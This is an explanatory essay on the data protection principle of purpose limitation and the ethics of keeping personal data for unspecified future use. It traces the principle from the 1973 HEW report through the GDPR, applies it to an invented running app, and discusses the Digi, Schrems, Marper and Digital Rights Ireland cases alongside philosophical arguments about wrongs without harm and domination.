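# Purpose limitation and the ethics of keeping user data for unspecified future use

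## What purpose limitation is and what counts as stockpiling

Purpose limitation is the data protection principle that an organisation collecting information about people should say what it wants the information for, and then use it only for that or for something closely related. The principle covers personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It is one of the fair information principles. According to *Open Data, Privacy, and Fair Information Principles* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Gray and van Eechoud, 2015), about a hundred countries have a privacy law that includes some version of these principles. The current European version, in the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires that personal data be "collected for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and that any further processing be compatible with those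 purposes. European law calls the organisation that keeps the data and decides on its use the "controller", or, in plainer language, the holder.

Stockpiling is keeping personal data with no definite purpose, because a use for it may appear later. It conflicts with purpose limitation almost by definition, since a holder that does not yet know the use cannot have named it. Stockpiling differs from secondary use, which is any use of data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. Either can happen without the other, since a company can keep data for twenty years without opening the files, or use it for a new purpose the morning after collecting it. Much of the disagreement about stockpiling is about whether keeping the data is wrong in itself, or whether only some of the uses that may follow are wrong.

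Purpose limitation has always allowed some reuse of data, though how much it should allow has been in question from the start. The Article 29 Working Party (2013), in which the European data protection authorities then met, described the principle as a compromise. People need to be able to predict what will happen to their data, but data already gathered can turn out to be useful for a purpose nobody specified at the start, and the Working Party saw value in allowing some of these new uses "within carefully balanced limits".

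### From 1973 to 1995

*Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a 1973 report by an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), contains an early statement of purpose limitation. The committee heard more than 100 witnesses on how computers were changing records about people, and it proposed five principles. Under the third, a person must have a way to stop an organisation that obtained information about him for one purpose from using it for another without his consent.

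Some of the committee's detailed safeguards dealt more directly with storage. Holders would have to publish a yearly notice stating each system's purposes and how long they kept the data. They would have to remove data from computer files once it was "no longer timely", and a person could contest the need to keep a record. The committee also noticed that installing a computer cost so much that a manager had good economic reason to spread the expense over as much data as possible.

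Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, write that America and Europe diverged in the 1970s. The United States applied the principles in earnest only to government, through the Privacy Act of 1974, and to credit reporting, while Europe extended them to the private sector generally.

International privacy guidelines followed from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy countries. OECD (1980) called for the purpose to be specified "not later than at the time of data collection". The data holder could later adopt a new purpose if it specified the change and the new purpose was "not incompatible" with the old one. Any other use required the person's consent or the authority of law. A memorandum accompanying the guidelines gives a reason for erasing or anonymising data that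 no longer serve a purpose. Once nobody is interested in the data, the holder may lose control over them, with a risk of theft or unauthorised copying. Even a well-meaning holder can neglect data in this way.

The guidelines were not binding, as Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues point out, and the motives behind them were partly commercial, because the United States in particular worried that European privacy laws would serve as trade barriers. Even so, OECD (2013) left the paragraphs on purpose unchanged when it revised the guidelines.

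A treaty followed within months, the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing* (1981), usually known as Convention 108. It obliges every state that joins it to write the principles into domestic law. The OECD tied the purpose to collection, whereas the Convention requires data to be "stored for specified and legitimate purposes", so storage itself needs a purpose. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) concludes that the law should not allow anyone "to store data for undefined purposes". The report is a commentary with no authority to settle what the treaty means, but this is about as direct a rejection of stockpiling as the early documents contain.

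The best-known rejection came two years later from West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The country had passed a law for a national census, with compulsory questions about housing, work, income sources and religious membership, and a fine for anyone who refused to answer. Citizens challenged the law, and the court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* recognised a right to "informational self-determination", which means that people may in principle decide for themselves whether to disclose their personal data and how it is used.

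The court began with the ability of computers to store facts about a person indefinitely, retrieve them in seconds and combine them with facts from elsewhere into a near-complete profile. People who cannot tell who knows what about them may start to hold back, for instance by avoiding a political assembly. Since a trivial fact can become revealing when linked to others, the court concluded that under automatic processing no data can safely be treated as insignificant, so nobody can judge how serious a demand for data is without knowing what the data is for. The legislature must therefore specify the purposes precisely, and the data must be suitable and necessary for them. The court held that gathering and retaining data that is not anonymous "for undefined or yet to be defined purposes" would be incompatible with these principles.

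The court limited that sentence to data the state compels citizens to hand over, so it does not directly cover a company whose customers signed up voluntarily. In the same judgment, the court made a large exception for statistics. It reasoned that statistics serve tasks no one can list in advance, and that a state forbidden to keep census data for later use would be unprepared for new developments. It therefore accepted multi-purpose storage for statistics, on condition that the offices keep the answers strictly confidential, delete names and other identifiers, and anonymise the rest as early as possible. On that basis it upheld most of the census. It struck down the provisions that let officials check census answers against the civil registers or pass individual records to other authorities, but it still allowed transfers for scientific purposes. Both sides of the later argument can therefore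 cite the judgment, because the court condemned open-ended retention of identifiable records but accepted that safeguards can sometimes substitute for a named purpose.

By 1990 the European Commission feared that diverging national laws would hinder trade inside the common market, so it proposed a single framework. After five years of negotiation, this became the Data Protection Directive of 1995, which applied the principles to most of the public and private sectors. The GDPR, enforceable since May 2018, replaced the Directive and kept its core.

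### Four rules that people run together

Purpose limitation is one of several related rules, and people arguing about stockpiling often mistakenly treat them as one. Hoofnagle and colleagues distinguish the rules using the example of a pizzeria that delivers.

When a pizzeria asks for a customer's address to deliver a pizza, purpose limitation means it may use the address only for that specific purpose or a compatible one. Data minimisation means a holder may process only the data its purpose requires, so the pizzeria may not collect the customer's religion or politics. Storage limitation means a holder may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. Deleting the address after the delivery would be ideal, though the pizzeria might reasonably keep it for a few months so that a returning customer doesn't have to give it again.

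A holder of personal data in Europe also needs one of six legal bases for processing it, even if the holder has a clear purpose, keeps minimal data and sets a deletion date. One is consent, and another is necessity for a contract, which covers the pizzeria giving a customer's address to its driver. A third, important for businesses, is legitimate interest. It doesn't require consent, but the holder must weigh its own interest against the rights of the person concerned. The pizzeria could probably rely on legitimate interest to post old customers a new menu.

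All of these requirements apply at once. A customer's consent does not release the pizzeria from minimisation or the duty to delete, so "the users agreed to it" is at best a partial legal defence. Minimisation and storage limitation also depend on a clear purpose, because both restrict data to what is necessary for that purpose. If the purpose is missing or vague, there is no way to judge how much data is necessary or how long to keep it.

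### A running app and three ways to stockpile

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example of a running app that records users' GPS routes to draw maps of their runs. Some users close their accounts, but the company keeps their routes because they "may be useful later". Years later, it wants to use the routes to train a model that predicts people's health.

When the accounts closed, the company kept the runners' data after it had served its purpose. Collecting the data was not wrong, since the runners wanted maps and the app needed their routes to draw them. The problem began at a fairly definite moment, when the app had no more maps to draw for these people, and deleting the data then would have prevented it. Under European law, this is mainly a problem of storage limitation.

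Collecting data with no purpose is a different case. Suppose the app had also logged the name of every wireless network a runner passed, which it did not need for the map, because an engineer thought the list might be useful later. This collection would be wrong from the first run. Deleting the list promptly would limit how long the app kept it but would not justify having collected it. Hoofnagle and colleagues interpret data minimisation as forbidding the collection of as much data as possible in case it proves useful.

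The hardest case to catch is data kept for a purpose too vague to exclude anything. Suppose the company's privacy notice had said that it keeps routes "to improve our services". That purpose is written down and announced in advance, but it is hard to think of a use it rules out. Better maps would improve the service, and so would advertisements for running shoes or a health forecast. A fair test of any stated purpose is whether someone could name a use of the data that the holder might want but that the purpose forbids. European practice has moved towards a test of this kind. Hoofnagle and colleagues list "product development" and "optimizing services" among the formulas that are too abstract to be lawful. *Article 29 Working Party gives new guidance*, a summary of the regulators' 2013 opinion by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says that "improving user experience", "marketing purposes" and "future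 research" will usually fail too, unless the holder adds more detail. That qualification matters most for "future research", because unforeseen uses have the strongest claim to be worthwhile in research.

In practice there is no sharp line between the cases. A company that keeps the old routes because they "may be useful later" is admitting that it has no purpose for them. If a lawyer changed the stated reason to "product development", the company would still hold the same data, and the former users would be in the same position. Anyone who objects to the first wording should presumably object to the second, but an inspector who checks only whether the paperwork includes a purpose would fail only the first.

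Machine learning has made old data of this sort much more attractive. In a conventional program, somebody decides beforehand which facts matter, and the rest go unused. To train a machine-learning model, engineers supply many records along with the outcomes they want to predict, and a procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters until it reproduces the patterns that connect the two. Nobody has to know the patterns in advance. The pace of a run, the slowing on hills and the lengthening gaps between outings might together indicate something about a person's heart, though the people who built the app were thinking only of maps. Hoofnagle and colleagues call the discovery of patterns that people had not anticipated, or could not even perceive, the very purpose of machine learning. A holder may therefore have a future use for a file that has no present one, but may be unable to specify that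 use until after the training, whereas purpose limitation requires it to be specified first.

The running company has an idea for using its old routes to predict health, but many of its former users have not heard from it in years. Lawyers would ask whether predicting health is compatible with the original purpose of drawing maps. The ethical question is wider and has four main answers. On the strict view, the holder must name a purpose in advance for every item it stores, so the company went wrong by keeping the routes, long before anyone thought of a health model. On the consent view, keeping people's data without their agreement is wrong whatever the holder intends, so a former user whom nobody asked has a complaint even if the model would save lives. On the use-based view, only harmful uses matter, so nobody has a grievance until the company does something damaging with the routes. Intermediate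 views hold that reuse can be legitimate if it fits the social setting in which the runners shared their routes, or if they gave broad consent, which is agreement to a range of future uses not yet known, usually within limits and with oversight by an independent body.

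## The strict view that every stored item needs a purpose named in advance

The case for the strict view starts from the fact that almost all data protection rules, including minimisation and storage limitation, need a clear purpose to work with. Even accuracy depends on purpose. A GPS trace that is ten metres off is accurate enough to tell a runner how far she went, but not to show which side of a stream the path is on. The GDPR accordingly requires holders to correct or erase data that is inaccurate for their purposes. Consent must be to one or more specific purposes, and each of the other five legal bases requires the processing to be necessary for something, such as a contract or a legal duty. A person who may object to a use, or demand deletion, can hardly decide whether to do so without knowing what the use is.

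According to the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), specifying the purpose is a prerequisite for the other data quality rules, and weakening purpose limitation would weaken all of them.

An opponent could reply that this argument doesn't show that purposes are indispensable, because a legislature could write safeguards that don't mention them. It could, for instance, order every company to delete all personal data after two years. But two years would be far too long for a pizzeria's delivery addresses and far too short for a pension fund's records, and anyone setting more sensible periods would have to ask what each kind of holder needs the data for.

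One reason to require the holder to name a purpose in advance, rather than when it finds one, is that people can still act on the information before their data is collected. As the Working Party points out, someone who knows what two companies plan to do with her data can choose the one that plans to do less. That choice protects her much less once a company has five years of her routes. Another reason is that a purpose chosen afterwards will nearly always suit the data, since the holder chose it by looking at what it had. A purpose written down at collection lets outsiders check later uses against it. Without one, a company can move gradually from maps to advertising and on to health scores without breaking any stated limit.

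The strict view rules out keeping data for a use that nobody can describe, but the holder doesn't have to be sure of ever using the data. One of the Working Party's examples is a government department that keeps certificates showing that its employees passed a security check, so that auditors can confirm that it follows the rules. An auditor may never come, but the staff know why the department has the certificates, legislation sets how long it may keep them, and the department can tell which ones it needs (only those of people who passed). A company that keeps invoices in case a customer sues is in much the same position.

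### How European law builds this in

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires purposes to be specified, explicit and legitimate, and further processing to be compatible with them. The Working Party explained each of the three adjectives. A purpose is specified if it is detailed enough to show which processing it covers. It is explicit if the holder has expressed it so that its own staff, the regulators and the people concerned all understand it in the same way, so a purpose known only to a manager doesn't count. It is legitimate if it is lawful in a broad sense that includes employment, consumer and discrimination law. For example, a shop that secretly varies its discounts according to whether a customer has an Asian surname may have a very specific purpose, but the purpose isn't legitimate.

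The most important word in the GDPR for stockpiling is probably "processing", which the regulation defines to include storage. Everything a holder does with data after collecting it, including leaving it on a disk, is further processing. Under European law, a company must therefore justify keeping data even if it does nothing else with it. Article 5(1)(e), on storage limitation, also limits how long the company may keep data in identifiable form, and Article 5(2) requires it to be able to demonstrate that it complies. A company that cannot explain why it still has a file has failed to comply, even if nobody shows that it misused the file.

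The time limit applies only to identifiable data, so a holder can avoid it by making the data truly anonymous. This is hard with running routes, because many start and finish at the runner's front door. The Working Party warned of a large grey area in which a holder believes its data is anonymous but a motivated outsider could still identify some of the people in it.

How specific a purpose has to be depends on who is collecting the data. "Future research" and "marketing purposes" are usually too vague, as Hogan Lovells reported, and the Working Party's list also includes "IT-security purposes", which many companies would consider clear. In the Working Party's examples, a boutique that posts a yearly catalogue to 200 customers can explain its purpose in a sentence or two, while a retailer that profiles customers across Europe to make personalised offers has to describe how it uses the data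 and disclose the criteria behind the profiles. A longer notice isn't always clearer, since a legalistic one may consist mainly of disclaimers. "Future research" doesn't specify who will study what, so an inspector could not use it to identify any field in the running app's files that the company didn't need.

### The compatibility test, applied to the running app

A holder that finds a new use for old data still has some ways forward. It may go ahead if the people concerned consent, or on the basis of a law that is necessary and proportionate to protect certain public interests. Otherwise it must apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4) of the GDPR, whose formal name is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016). The holder has to consider five factors:

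- the link between the original purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data
- the possible consequences for those people
- the safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

Other considerations may count too, and the article doesn't specify how much weight each one has. If the new use passes, the holder needs no separate legal basis for it.

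A 2012 European Commission draft would have made the test much weaker by letting a holder justify an incompatible use with almost any new legal basis. The Working Party objected that this would erode the whole principle and recommended a list of factors instead. Its list had four factors because it counted the nature of the data and the effect on people as one.

Suppose the running company wants to use its stored routes to fix errors in its maps, such as a missing bridge where dozens of runners cross a river. Suppose it also wants to build the model that predicts people's health.

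The link is close in the first case, since the company collected the routes to draw maps and correcting a map is part of drawing it. For the health model, the closeness of the link depends on how one describes the original purpose. Heart disease has little to do with "drawing maps of runs" but quite a lot to do with "helping people exercise". The Working Party wanted holders to look at the substance of the relationship between the two purposes and at how the people involved commonly understand the original one. On that standard the narrower description seems right, because the runners asked for a map. Still, somebody has to choose the description, and that choice largely determines the result.

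The test of context is what a reasonable person in the runner's position would expect. She would expect the company to fix its maps, but a health forecast would probably surprise her, especially if she had closed her account years ago. The balance of power between the two sides also matters, including how easily a customer could have gone elsewhere. These customers could leave and did, which would normally help a company's case but here weakens it, because closing the account was the obvious way to tell the company that the arrangement was over.

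Both cases involve the same routes, but the nature of the data still distinguishes them. Location data is not among the legally protected special categories, such as health or religion, but the Working Party thought it needed special protection anyway. One of its examples is a website where teenagers plot running routes, which keeps the routes private by default and advises users not to map their home or school. The health model goes further because it derives medical information from data that isn't medical. The Working Party considered such inferences usually more worrying than the underlying data. It illustrated this with a department store whose software works out from ordinary purchases that a teenage girl is pregnant, and whose advertisements lead her father to find out. An assessor who looked only at the data the company holds would miss the main objection to the health model, which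 concerns what the company plans to infer.

Fixing the maps has almost no consequences for the runners, unless the working copy leaks. The health model might warn someone about a heart condition, or an insurer might use it to raise her premium. The assessment covers both benefits and harms, including the distress of losing control over one's information. The Working Party also held that the more uncertain the impact, the less likely the use is to be compatible, which is a problem for any exploratory project.

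As safeguards, the company could remove the names from the routes, cut a few hundred metres off each end, and delete the working copy once the map is correct. It could do much of this for the health model too, but training needs known outcomes, so someone has to link the routes to medical facts about the same runners. The most useful safeguard for the health model is what the Working Party called functional separation, which means ensuring that nobody uses the data to make decisions about the individuals in it. A company that wants only general patterns and can guarantee this separation has an arguable case. To score particular customers, a company would almost always need their opt-in consent.

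The map corrections therefore pass and the individual health scores fail, with the search for general patterns somewhere in between. Assessors have to judge how far good safeguards can make up for a missing link between purposes. In another of the Working Party's invented cases, a telecommunications company gives a transport department the locations of its customers' phones, which the department uses to calculate traffic speeds. Customers wouldn't expect this, and the purposes are unrelated. Yet effective anonymisation removes most of the concern, and the resulting traffic measures reduce road deaths. An assessor who gave more weight to the link might well have stopped the project at the start.

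The routes of people who closed their accounts raise a further difficulty. Recital 50 of the GDPR, part of the explanatory preamble, describes the compatibility test as a step a holder takes after meeting all the requirements for the original processing. The company had kept those routes for years with no purpose before anyone thought of the missing bridge. On a strict reading, it shouldn't use them even to fix the map, although doing so would hurt nobody and help other runners. Defenders of the strict view would accept that result, since the company would otherwise benefit from having kept data it should have deleted.

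### Research and statistics

European law moves furthest from the strict view when the new use is research. Under Article 5(1)(b), further processing for scientific or historical research, statistics, or archiving in the public interest doesn't count as incompatible with the original purpose, as long as the holder has suitable safeguards. Article 5(1)(e) also lets the holder keep identifiable data for longer if it will process the data only for these purposes, so a company could not use this provision to keep old routes for both research and advertising.

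The 1995 Directive had a similar exception, but the Working Party denied that it gave researchers a general licence. It said researchers should anonymise the data if they could, use coded data if they couldn't, and use directly identifiable data only if the research would otherwise fail. Nobody should use the results for or against any particular person in the data. For health data and other highly sensitive information, the Working Party wanted consent in principle, with exceptions only for important public-interest research that could not be done any other way. However, it interpreted "statistical purposes" broadly enough to include commercial market research.

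"Future research" is too vague a reason to collect data, yet research is a favoured reason to reuse it. This is because a researcher reusing old records normally has a specific study by then, with a question and a list of the data it needs, so an outsider can judge whether it needs that much. A company that keeps everything for future research has no such study to show. The longer storage period allowed for research fits this explanation less well, because a holder could claim that its data "will be" used for research without saying which research. This allowance is probably the nearest the GDPR comes to permitting a stockpile, and broad consent is one attempt to limit it. Whether training an AI model can count as research is a separate dispute.

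### Digi: a good reason to copy, and none to keep

Digi is one of Hungary's leading internet and television providers. In April 2018, after one of its servers failed, it copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to run tests and correct errors. It finished the work but did not delete the copy. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker", someone who breaks into systems to report their weaknesses, told Digi that he had reached data on about 322,000 people, and sent a line from the test database as proof. Digi fixed the fault, deleted the database and reported the breach to the Hungarian data protection authority. The authority fined it 100 million forints (about €248,000) for storing identifiable data for nearly 18 months with no purpose.

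Digi challenged the decision, and the Budapest High Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the rules. In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), the Court of Justice treated copying the data and keeping the copy as separate matters.

Copying the data was further processing, and the two sides disagreed about its purpose. Digi said it wanted to keep customers' data accessible until it had corrected the errors, which would make the purpose the same as the original one. The authority said the purpose was testing, which was different. The court assumed that Digi had created the database to run tests and correct errors, and looked for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the old purpose and the new processing. It found the processing closely enough linked to the subscription contracts,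 because errors in a customer database can spoil the service that customers have paid for. It also found that the processing would not surprise customers. It saw no sign that the data was sensitive or that the testing itself had harmed anyone, but left the Hungarian court to check. Digi had not collected the data for testing, so on this point the law is more lenient than a pure version of the strict view would be.

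The Court of Justice was much stricter about keeping the data. Processing that starts out lawful can become unlawful with time, and a holder must erase data once it has served its purposes. Digi argued that it had failed to delete the database because of an oversight. The court considered this irrelevant, since the only question was whether the company had kept the data longer than it needed to.

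On the court's interpretation, Digi's storage of the test database became unlawful when the tests were over, and would have been just as unlawful if no hacker had found the file. Someone who thinks that only uses matter could still say that the real failure was one of security. According to *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, an account of the case by the law firm Bird & Bird, the authority did find that the failure to delete the database had directly allowed the breach. The case also supports the old OECD warning that holders neglect data nobody is interested in any more, since Digi needed its live customer records every day but nobody needed the test copy.

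### Schrems v Meta: a purpose with no natural limit

Meta, the owner of Facebook, did have a purpose for its data, which was targeted advertising, but almost any data would serve it. *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems* (SCL, 2024) reports that in 2018 Meta introduced new terms of service in the EU, which people had to accept to use Facebook. Maximilian Schrems, a data protection activist, accepted them. He said that he then regularly received advertisements and event invitations aimed at gay people. He had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion, and one question before the court was whether this entitled Meta to use other information about his orientation.

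In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that Schrems's public statement about his sexual orientation did not authorise Meta to process other data about it, possibly gathered from other companies' websites and apps, to show him personalised advertising. The court also ruled that data minimisation forbids a platform from targeting advertising with everything it has obtained about a person, regardless of the data's age or type. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CJEU Rules that Principle of Minimization Limits the Personal Data*, a law firm's note, quotes the court as calling unlimited storage for this purpose a "disproportionate interference" with users' rights.

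This exposes a gap in the strict view. An advertising system can nearly always make some use of one more fact about a person, old or new, so a company could name its purpose in advance, stick to it, and still keep everything for ever. The running app could do the same if its stated purpose were to make its maps as accurate as possible, because that job is never finished. The ruling stopped Meta on grounds of proportionality, by comparing the intrusion with the aim. Supporters of the strict view will like the result, but they have to admit that the limit did not come from the stated purpose. The ruling also leaves open how many months or years would be acceptable.

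### Can a hoped-for use be a legitimate interest?

A company that wants to keep former users' data without asking them would probably rely on legitimate interest as its legal basis. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party in 2018, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024) on 10 November 2026. The guidelines set three conditions for using this basis. The company must be pursuing a legitimate interest, it must need the data for that interest and have no reasonably available, less intrusive method that would work as well, and the interests and rights of the person concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. An interest meets the first condition only if it is "lawful, clearly articulated and present and effective".

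A company that keeps routes because they may be useful later will struggle to show a "present" interest, because it is describing one that it hopes to have one day. Its lawyers might answer that it already has an interest in keeping its options open, much as an investor will pay today for the right to buy shares next year. This is partly right, since old data can be worth money before anyone has a plan for it. But the investor can say which shares, while an interest in having options applies equally to every file the company owns. If that interest were good enough, the first condition would exclude almost nothing. The other two conditions would also be very hard to apply, because nobody can tell whether an undescribed use requires names and complete routes, or weigh it against the interests of the runner.

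A merely hoped-for use therefore seems to fail the EDPB's test, though a planned use might pass even if it hasn't started yet. If the company had designed a health study, set a date for it and worked out which parts of the routes it needed, it would have a present interest in keeping those parts, though the runners' interests could still outweigh it. The board also expects holders to assess these interests before processing starts. Since storage is processing, the running company should have made that assessment before it decided to keep the routes, rather than when somebody proposed the health model.

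### Are the rules too easy to evade, or too vague to follow?

Critics of purpose limitation conclude that the rule is empty because lawyers can draft a purpose to cover almost anything. The Working Party reported that holders in some member states had defined their purposes in very broad terms, and it feared that regulators would encourage more of this if they compared new uses only with the written text. It said that if a notice is misleading or doesn't match what the holder does, the regulator should work out the actual purpose from the facts and from what people could reasonably have expected. In one of its examples, a photo-sharing site promises to share pictures only as its users wish. It later gives them 30 days to remove their photos and treats anyone who doesn't as having agreed to let it use the photos for any purpose. The Working Party thought that such consent was unlikely to be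 enough.

That deals with companies acting in bad faith, but an honest company can have trouble too, because there is no obvious point at which to stop dividing a purpose into smaller ones. The Working Party itself observed that one can split the handling of a benefit claim into checking the person's identity, checking eligibility and consulting other agencies' records. One could split each of those again. Probably the best test is whether someone could use the stated purpose to decide which data is unnecessary and when to delete the rest. "Drawing maps of the user's runs" passes this test, but "improving our services" does not. A company gains less than it might hope from listing thirty narrow purposes, because all the requirements apply to each one separately, and it would have to show what data each one needed. The rule is therefore more than a formality, but only if somebody reads the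 list critically.

There is better evidence for the complaint that compatibility is too uncertain to guide anyone. Under the 1995 Directive, regulators applied different tests. The Working Party found that the test in Belgium was sometimes what the person could reasonably expect, while in Germany and the Netherlands it was a balance of interests, and in Britain and Greece it was tied to fairness, lawfulness and transparency. The Working Party's own worked examples often end with phrases like "borderline case" or an appeal to common sense. It compared the store that predicted pregnancy with a garden retailer that offers a customer a cheap lawnmower just as her old one starts to fail. Both shops profile their customers to sell them things, and the Working Party distinguished them partly by how objectionable most people would find the method.

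The GDPR has since reduced the uncertainty by giving every member state the same five factors, and Digi reduced it further by requiring a close link. The remaining uncertainty does less damage than it would in criminal law, because a company that can't tell whether a use is compatible can ask for consent or leave the data alone. The runner has no similar way to protect herself against a wrong guess. But predictability for people like her was one of the main reasons for the principle, and she can hardly predict what a company will do with her routes if specialists can't predict what the law allows.

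Abolishing the compatibility test and requiring fresh consent for every new purpose could make the rule more certain, but it would hinder uses like one that the Working Party thought was probably compatible. In that example, a carmaker discovers a fault that could cause serious accidents and asks the national vehicle registry for the current owners' addresses. The legislation doesn't mention such requests, but a contract forbids the carmaker to use the addresses for anything else. Under the stricter rule, the owners would keep driving the cars while the registry tried to find each of them and ask permission.

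## The view that keeping data without consent is wrong whatever the holder intends

Under the strict view, a company may keep people's data without asking them, provided it named a precise enough purpose in advance and sticks to it. European law allows this too, since consent is only one of its six legal bases. People who hold the consent view think that a purpose, however well drafted, is no substitute for the person's agreement.Their argument against the running company has five premises:

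1. A person has a claim that others not keep information about her without her consent.
2. The running company is keeping its former users' routes, which are information about them.
3. Those users have not consented to this.
4. Keeping something in breach of a person's claim wrongs her, unless some reason is weighty enough to override the claim.
5. There is no such reason here.

If these premises are true, the company wrongs its former users by keeping their routes. None of the premises is about its intentions. The first four would be true whether the company planned to sell the routes to insurers, hoped to find early signs of heart disease, or had forgotten that it had them. The fifth depends on whether keeping the routes really is necessary for something important enough. A company with a medical project may seem to have a better reason to keep them than a company with no plans, but it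 can sincerely hope to save lives with data that turns out to be useless.

Most of the dispute is about the first premise. Its supporters variously appeal to people's authority over their own affairs, the danger of uncontrolled power, and the decisions of European courts.

### A wrong that does no damage

A wrong violates somebody's claim, while a harm leaves somebody worse off. Calo (2021) draws a similar distinction between privacy violations and privacy harms in *Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, and holds that each can occur without the other. In an interview with Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, he gave the example of a driver who breaks the law but hurts nobody by running a red light in the middle of the night with no one around.

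Calo defines a privacy harm as either the unwanted sense of being watched or the actual use of information against a person. One of his examples of the second kind is the use of a drunk-driving suspect's blood as evidence, which harms the suspect, though few people would say it wrongs him. If the old routes sit unread on a disk and the former users don't know the company kept them, neither kind of harm has occurred. Anyone who thinks the company has already done something bad to those users must therefore argue that it wronged them without harming them, or defend a broader definition of harm than Calo's.

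The difference matters to American litigants. Citron and Solove (2022) complain that courts in the United States leave countless privacy violations without a remedy because they see no legally recognised harm. Under two Supreme Court decisions, *Spokeo v. Robins* and *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, federal courts can reach that conclusion even when Congress disagrees about what counts as harm.

Trespass is the usual example of a wrong that does no damage. In a case that the philosopher Arthur Ripstein discusses, a man enters someone's house while the owner is at work and naps in the owner's bed. He breaks nothing, and the owner never finds out. Most people think he has still wronged the owner. According to John Gardner's commentary on Ripstein's book *Private Wrongs* (2016), Ripstein's explanation is that each of us has a reserved sphere of authority over our own body and property. The intruder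 made a decision that belonged to the owner, and this would be true even if he had been exhausted or had left the bed tidier than he found it.

Applied to the running app, the argument gives the runner the same authority over who keeps a record of her movements. But the analogy has a gap, because Ripstein's sphere covers bodies and property, and information about a person is neither. Someone asleep in a bed stops others from using it, whereas the company's copy of a route takes nothing from the runner and is stored on the company's own disk. Other people, such as the neighbour who sees her set off at six every morning, also know things about her without her permission.

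A defender can narrow the analogy to meet this objection. The neighbour saw what anyone could see, but the runner gave the company her routes so it could draw her maps, then closed her account. The company is more like a guest who stays after the host has asked him to leave than a stranger who breaks in, but that guest is trespassing too. This version is more convincing, but it supports only the smaller claim that people have a say over information they handed over on certain terms, not over everything that anyone knows about them.

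If the trespass argument works, it shows that keeping data without consent is wrong, but not that it harms anyone. It also assumes that privacy is control over information about oneself. Philosophers who think privacy is lost only when somebody looks at the information would reject that assumption.

### Power that nobody has used

The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person can be unfree even if nobody interferes with her. The usual example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) and elsewhere, is a kind or lazy slaveholder. He may leave an enslaved man alone for years, but the man can do as he likes only while the slaveholder lets him. Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to someone's uncontrolled power to interfere in one's choices, whether or not they use it. On this account, a free person needs protection even from people who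 have no wish to interfere, because they might change their minds.

The privacy philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to data in a lecture at Brown University. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2016), in *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use*, reports that she was answering people who want to regulate how companies and governments use data but not whether they collect it. In his summary, she replied that a collector gains the power to curtail people's freedom, and that this power is itself a harm even if the collector never uses it.

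In *Privacy in the Republic*, Roberts (2019) imagines that someone reads his browsing history without his knowledge and tells a second person about it, while a third overhears. None of them does anything with the information, and he never finds out. Roberts argues that he is still harmed, because all three now have a power over him that he doesn't control. His options depend on their continuing goodwill, whatever their current motives. This harm is hard to explain if harm has to involve interference, or at least a feeling of being watched that changes how he behaves.

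The old routes put the company in a similar position. They show where a runner lives, when she is usually out and perhaps whose house she stays at. The company could sell them to an insurer or give them to a former partner, and since she has already closed her account, she can't threaten to leave. Roberts also discusses a real case in which large British construction companies kept a secret database of 3,200 workers they regarded as troublemakers, reportedly with help from the police. The people with access to it could shut a worker out of the industry. If the domination argument is right, a worker on the list was in their power before any employer looked him up.

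Roberts, like Nissenbaum in Schneier's summary, describes the power itself as a harm. That is right if being less free already makes a person worse off. But if a harm has to affect how someone's life actually goes, a runner whose file nobody opens has not been harmed. She may still have been wronged, since philosophers who write about domination generally regard it as unjust, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they more often assume its injustice than explain it.

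In a passage that Roberts quotes, the philosopher David Archard argues that if someone can't act on her own decisions merely because others know her secrets, her real problem is a weak personality. Roberts replies with evidence that such reactions are normal. In a survey for a British government committee that reported in 1972, respondents ranked privacy first among seven social or civil rights issues. Participants in a later study by Christena Nippert-Eng considered the blow to their sense of themselves far more significant than the practical consequences of a privacy violation. This is a good answer to Archard, but it concerns people who know what has happened to them. Many of the former runners presumably don't know, so in their case the argument has to rest on the company's power alone.

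### What the European courts decided

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees respect for private life. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of two former suspects. S., a minor, had been acquitted of attempted robbery, and the authorities had dropped a charge that Marper had harassed his partner. The police still kept the fingerprints, cell samples and DNA profiles of both, under a law that let them do so indefinitely.

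The court held that the "mere storing" of data about someone's private life interferes with the right to respect for private life, and that the later use of the data has "no bearing on that finding". The British government had argued that a DNA profile was only a sequence of numbers, which would affect nobody unless it matched a trace from a crime scene, and that S. and Marper were really worried about future uses that might never happen. The court found that worry legitimate because genetics was advancing so quickly that nobody could predict what the samples might one day reveal. It made no difference that the police had extracted only a little of the information, or that no immediate harm had followed. Fingerprints reveal much less, but the court said that keeping even these without consent "cannot be regarded as neutral or insignificant".

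The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar conclusion about telephone and internet records in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). A European directive required telecommunications companies to record who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said, and to keep the records for between six months and two years in case the authorities needed them to investigate serious crime. The court held that this obligation "constitutes in itself an interference" with the right to privacy, regardless of whether the data was sensitive or the storage had inconvenienced anyone. It held that giving the authorities access to the data was a further interference.

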